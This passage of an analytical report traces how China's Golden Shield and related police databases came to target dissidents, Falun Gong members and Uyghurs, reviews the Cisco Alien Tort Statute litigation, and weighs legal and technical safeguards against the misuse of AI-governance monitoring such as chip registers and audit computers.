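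For years, outsiders had little evidence of how police used the system against critics. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada found two main sources for the claim that the system targeted dissidents: an American campaign group and the economist He Qinglian. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, provided better evidence. It drew on thousands of pages of classified blueprints that a whistleblower had taken out of China and the Associated Press had verified.

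The blueprints date from 2009, when a state-owned defence contractor, Huadi, was working with IBM on the Golden Shield's second phase. They list "Consolidate Communist Party rule" among the aims and describe databases that would track hundreds of thousands of people online. The investigation also reports that officers used the system in 2015 to identify human rights lawyers and detained hundreds of them. IBM called any dealings it had with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it knew of no current abuse.

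Blueprints are better evidence of what a system was for than of how an officer used it in a particular arrest. They also weaken the case that the Golden Shield drifted from its original purpose. If its designers meant it to keep the party in power, police who used it to find human rights lawyers were using it as intended.

Police monitoring of drug users more clearly shows tools spreading from one group to another. China Brief's *"Key Individuals Management" and the Roots of China's Anti-Muslim Surveillance System*, by Emile Dirks, describes a police database from 2006 that covers more than two million registered drug users. When one of them checks into a hotel with a national identity number, the system alerts the nearest police, who can come and demand a urine test.

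By 2008 a software company was selling police a similar product with a category for members of "evil cults", the government's term for groups such as Falun Gong. Officers could record who had introduced a believer to the group, where they practised and their "level of obsession". National guidelines from 2007 set out the kinds of people police should watch. Dirks read more than 70 local notices and found that officials had added migrants, the mentally ill and petitioners (people with complaints against the authorities).

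Dirks relied mostly on public notices, tenders and advertising. A category in a product doesn't show how many police forces used it. The later databases copied the first one's method but may not have shared its records. Still, there is good evidence that local police watched more kinds of people than the written rules named.

The most serious case is in Xinjiang, where officials combined records from banks, railways and phone companies in a central police database. Most of these companies had collected the records for ordinary business. According to leaked documents that Kang cites, software using the combined data flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of 2017, and police detained most of them. Engineers once had to rush out a correction to free hundreds of people whom a software error had classified as high-risk. The Xinjiang government denies large-scale human rights violations.

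Engineers told the news agency that Xinjiang's databases were still unconnected in 2009. That separation gave people some protection, but only until the government decided to end it. Cloud companies' customer records, chip registries and chatbot transcripts would also start out in separate places, and a government could learn much more from them by combining them.

### The Cisco case

In 2011 a group of Falun Gong members sued Cisco in an American court. They said the company had designed parts of the Golden Shield for the Chinese authorities, knowing that police would use them to find, detain and torture believers. One plaintiff said officers beat her with an electric baton while referring to information from the system. Another said his torturers brought up his emails and a Falun Gong website he had created anonymously.

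Cisco denies the accusations and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, says it doesn't customise its products to help repression. Some of its documents are awkward for this defence. Associated Press' *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) describes a leaked document that presented the Golden Shield as a sales opportunity and quoted a Chinese official calling Falun Gong an "evil cult". A 2008 presentation claimed that Cisco's products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

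An appeals court let the main claims against Cisco continue in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023). At that stage, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide only whether the law would allow a case based on them, so the court didn't find that Cisco had done what the plaintiffs alleged. Judge Marsha Berzon wrote the opinion, and Judge Morgan Christen dissented in part.

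The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 23 June 2026. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a law from 1789 that lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the Court held that courts may not create new rights to sue over such violations and that there is no liability for helping someone else commit them. The Court also rejected a claim against Cisco executives under a 1991 law on torture. The judgment, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al.* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026), returned the case to the appeals court, which must now apply the ruling.

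The Supreme Court didn't examine the evidence against Cisco, so its ruling doesn't settle whether the company did anything wrong. In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026), a former American war crimes ambassador who joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticises the justices for closing off the inquiry. He notes that victims may still be able to sue in state or foreign courts.

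| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment at China's border attacked foreign websites in 2015 | Network tests and the victims' records | Established |
| The Chinese government operated that equipment | Its location, code and targets | Very likely |
| The Golden Shield's aims included political control | Classified blueprints from 2009 | Well supported |
| Cisco knew that officials wanted to suppress Falun Gong | Its own leaked documents | Well supported |
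| Cisco tailored its products for that purpose | Sales presentations and the plaintiffs' claims | Disputed |
| Police used Golden Shield data while torturing the plaintiffs | The plaintiffs' accounts | Alleged, and no court has tested it |

### Secret rules and no appeal

The authorities could put these systems to new uses partly because few people could see the rules. China publishes no list of blocked websites, so outsiders have to guess which sites to test. Researchers often start with a list of the world's most popular websites and Citizen Lab's list of sites on sensitive subjects.

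About 94% of the blocked names in Geedge's leaked files were on neither list, which shows how much this approach can miss. Sheffey and colleagues found the names by searching the leaked archives, including old versions of the company's code and the text in images. The file names suggest that some of the names missing from both lists came from Geedge's customers' blocklists.

The 94% figure covers only names in one company's files, so outsiders hadn't necessarily missed 94% of all censorship. Some research projects also test hundreds of millions of domains without relying on either list. But a list from the censors' side became available only through a leak. A citizen who suspected that officials had begun to block business news as well as pornography would have had no official list to check.

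Even someone who finds out about misuse may have nobody to complain to. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu whose land local officials seized in 2009. In June 2015 a judge ruled the seizure illegal. Weeks later police rounded up human rights lawyers across the country, and the court then overturned the ruling and dismissed the family's case without a trial. The Yangs tried to take their complaint to Beijing, but police tracked them and repeatedly stopped them on the way.

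The agencies that might oversee the system also tend to use it. The industry ministry regulates the state-owned providers whose links carry the border filter. The police ministry runs the Golden Shield. According to *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024), that ministry's political security bureau and local branches do most of the country's domestic political spying. An official who reported misuse would probably be telling a colleague of the person responsible.

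Monitoring is even harder to control when agencies share the data. By 2011 the police ministry was exchanging information with the central bank, the foreign ministry and the civil aviation authorities. The Chinese journalist Michael Anti has said that other ministries must pay the police for access to identity records, though the Canadian board couldn't confirm this. If he is right, the police ministry has a financial reason to find new uses for its data.

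### What would keep AI monitoring within limits

Researchers and lawyers have suggested several ways to keep AI monitoring from being used for other purposes. Technology can enforce some of them, but others work only as long as governments obey their own laws.

| Safeguard | What enforces it | What a later government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Law, though software can show which version is running | Change the rules or make them secret |
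| Control shared between rivals | Technology and a treaty | Withdraw, or agree with the rival on new uses |
| Only agreed answers leave the site | Mostly technology | Negotiate or order new questions |
| Court orders | Law | Lower the standard or exempt an agency |
| Expiry dates | Law, and technology if the access keys expire too | Renew the powers |

Publishing the rules is the easiest safeguard. An AI company could check that officials had asked only for what the rules allow, and journalists could notice when a definition became broader. A cryptographic commitment could also prove that the software in an audit room is the version everyone agreed on. But a published rule can still be a bad one. China published its requirement that data centres hand over access logs without specifying which agencies could ask for them.

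Shared control is a much stronger safeguard. If an audit computer accepted new rules only when both the United States and China had signed them with separate digital keys, neither government could quietly add a rule. Either could still leave the treaty or seize the equipment on its own territory, but the other would notice. China has never needed a rival's approval to change the rules of its border filter.

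Shared control protects only the parties who share it. If two governments both wanted to know who was asking chatbots about protests, they could sign a rule to search for those users, and the system would run it as designed. Users couldn't block the rule because they don't have a key. A treaty could give one to a court or an independent body, although governments would probably resist letting outsiders veto changes to a security agreement.

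Limiting the answers protects AI models very well. Cankaya's design would let a result out only if both sides' computers agreed on it, and one proposed AI inspector could answer only true, false, unsure or error. A choice among four answers carries two bits of information. At 1,000 answers a day, a verifier would receive 2,000 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 4 billion days, or about 11 million years

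Limiting the length of answers protects people much less than it protects larger secrets, because a secret about a person can be very small. If officials could choose their own questions, 30 yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one user from a billion, since each answer can halve the number of people left and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The list of permitted questions therefore matters more than the length of the answers. "Did this workload use an approved model?" and "Did this user criticise the president?" both take a one-word answer, but the second reveals far more about a person.

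Court orders would help most with readable content, such as a customer's training data or a user's conversations. An audit computer could require a judge's digital signature before opening a file. But a signature wouldn't show that the judge had read the application, and the Yangs' case shows that a favourable ruling offers little protection when other officials can have it overturned. Lu's argument implies that officials in the United States could probably collect customer names and chip-hours without a warrant, so courts would do little to limit a register of this information.

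An expiry date forces a legislature to vote again if it wants to keep the law, perhaps after the fear that produced it has faded. But the equipment may outlast the law. When Sandvine left Pakistan, its hardware stayed and Geedge built on it. A better rule would make the access keys expire and require companies to remove the taps. Old records would also have to be deleted, which conflicts with Cankaya's plan to deter cheating by re-examining them years later with better software. Governments would have to choose a deletion date that gives up some of this deterrence to keep the archive smaller.

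### Citizens, companies and rival governments

How well these safeguards work depends on whether the monitored party can respond to abuse. Chinese citizens can't inspect the Golden Shield, opt out of it or vote out the people who run it. Two rival governments in an AI treaty would each have engineers who could examine the equipment, and either government could leave. A government that used an audit to steal a model would therefore risk losing its own ability to monitor the other side's data centres. That risk is a much better restraint than a promise, though it would fail if one side valued the stolen model more than the treaty.

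A regulator that watches a few AI companies falls between these cases. The companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists, as Nvidia has shown in Congress, and would probably challenge an order that threatened their trade secrets, but they have less reason to defend their users. A company that needs a regulator's approval for its next model might well hand over some chat transcripts to stay on good terms, and the users might never find out.

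A register of chips and large training runs would be hard to turn against ordinary people, because it would mostly describe companies and machines. An official could still abuse it, for example by delaying a political opponent's data centre. A log that includes conversations is far more dangerous, because it could serve the same purposes as China's police databases. Dean and Larsen's proposal to log every workload would be safer if auditors could verify the totals without needing companies to keep transcripts.

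Companies that build monitoring equipment might also restrain governments by refusing to sell it, but the Cisco ruling has weakened one incentive to refuse. If an American company sold an AI monitoring system to a government that used it to find dissidents, foreign victims could no longer sue the company under the Alien Tort Statute for helping. The Supreme Court suggested that Congress or the president might provide a remedy instead. Congress could pass a new law on suppliers' liability, or extend export controls to monitoring equipment as well as the chips it monitors.
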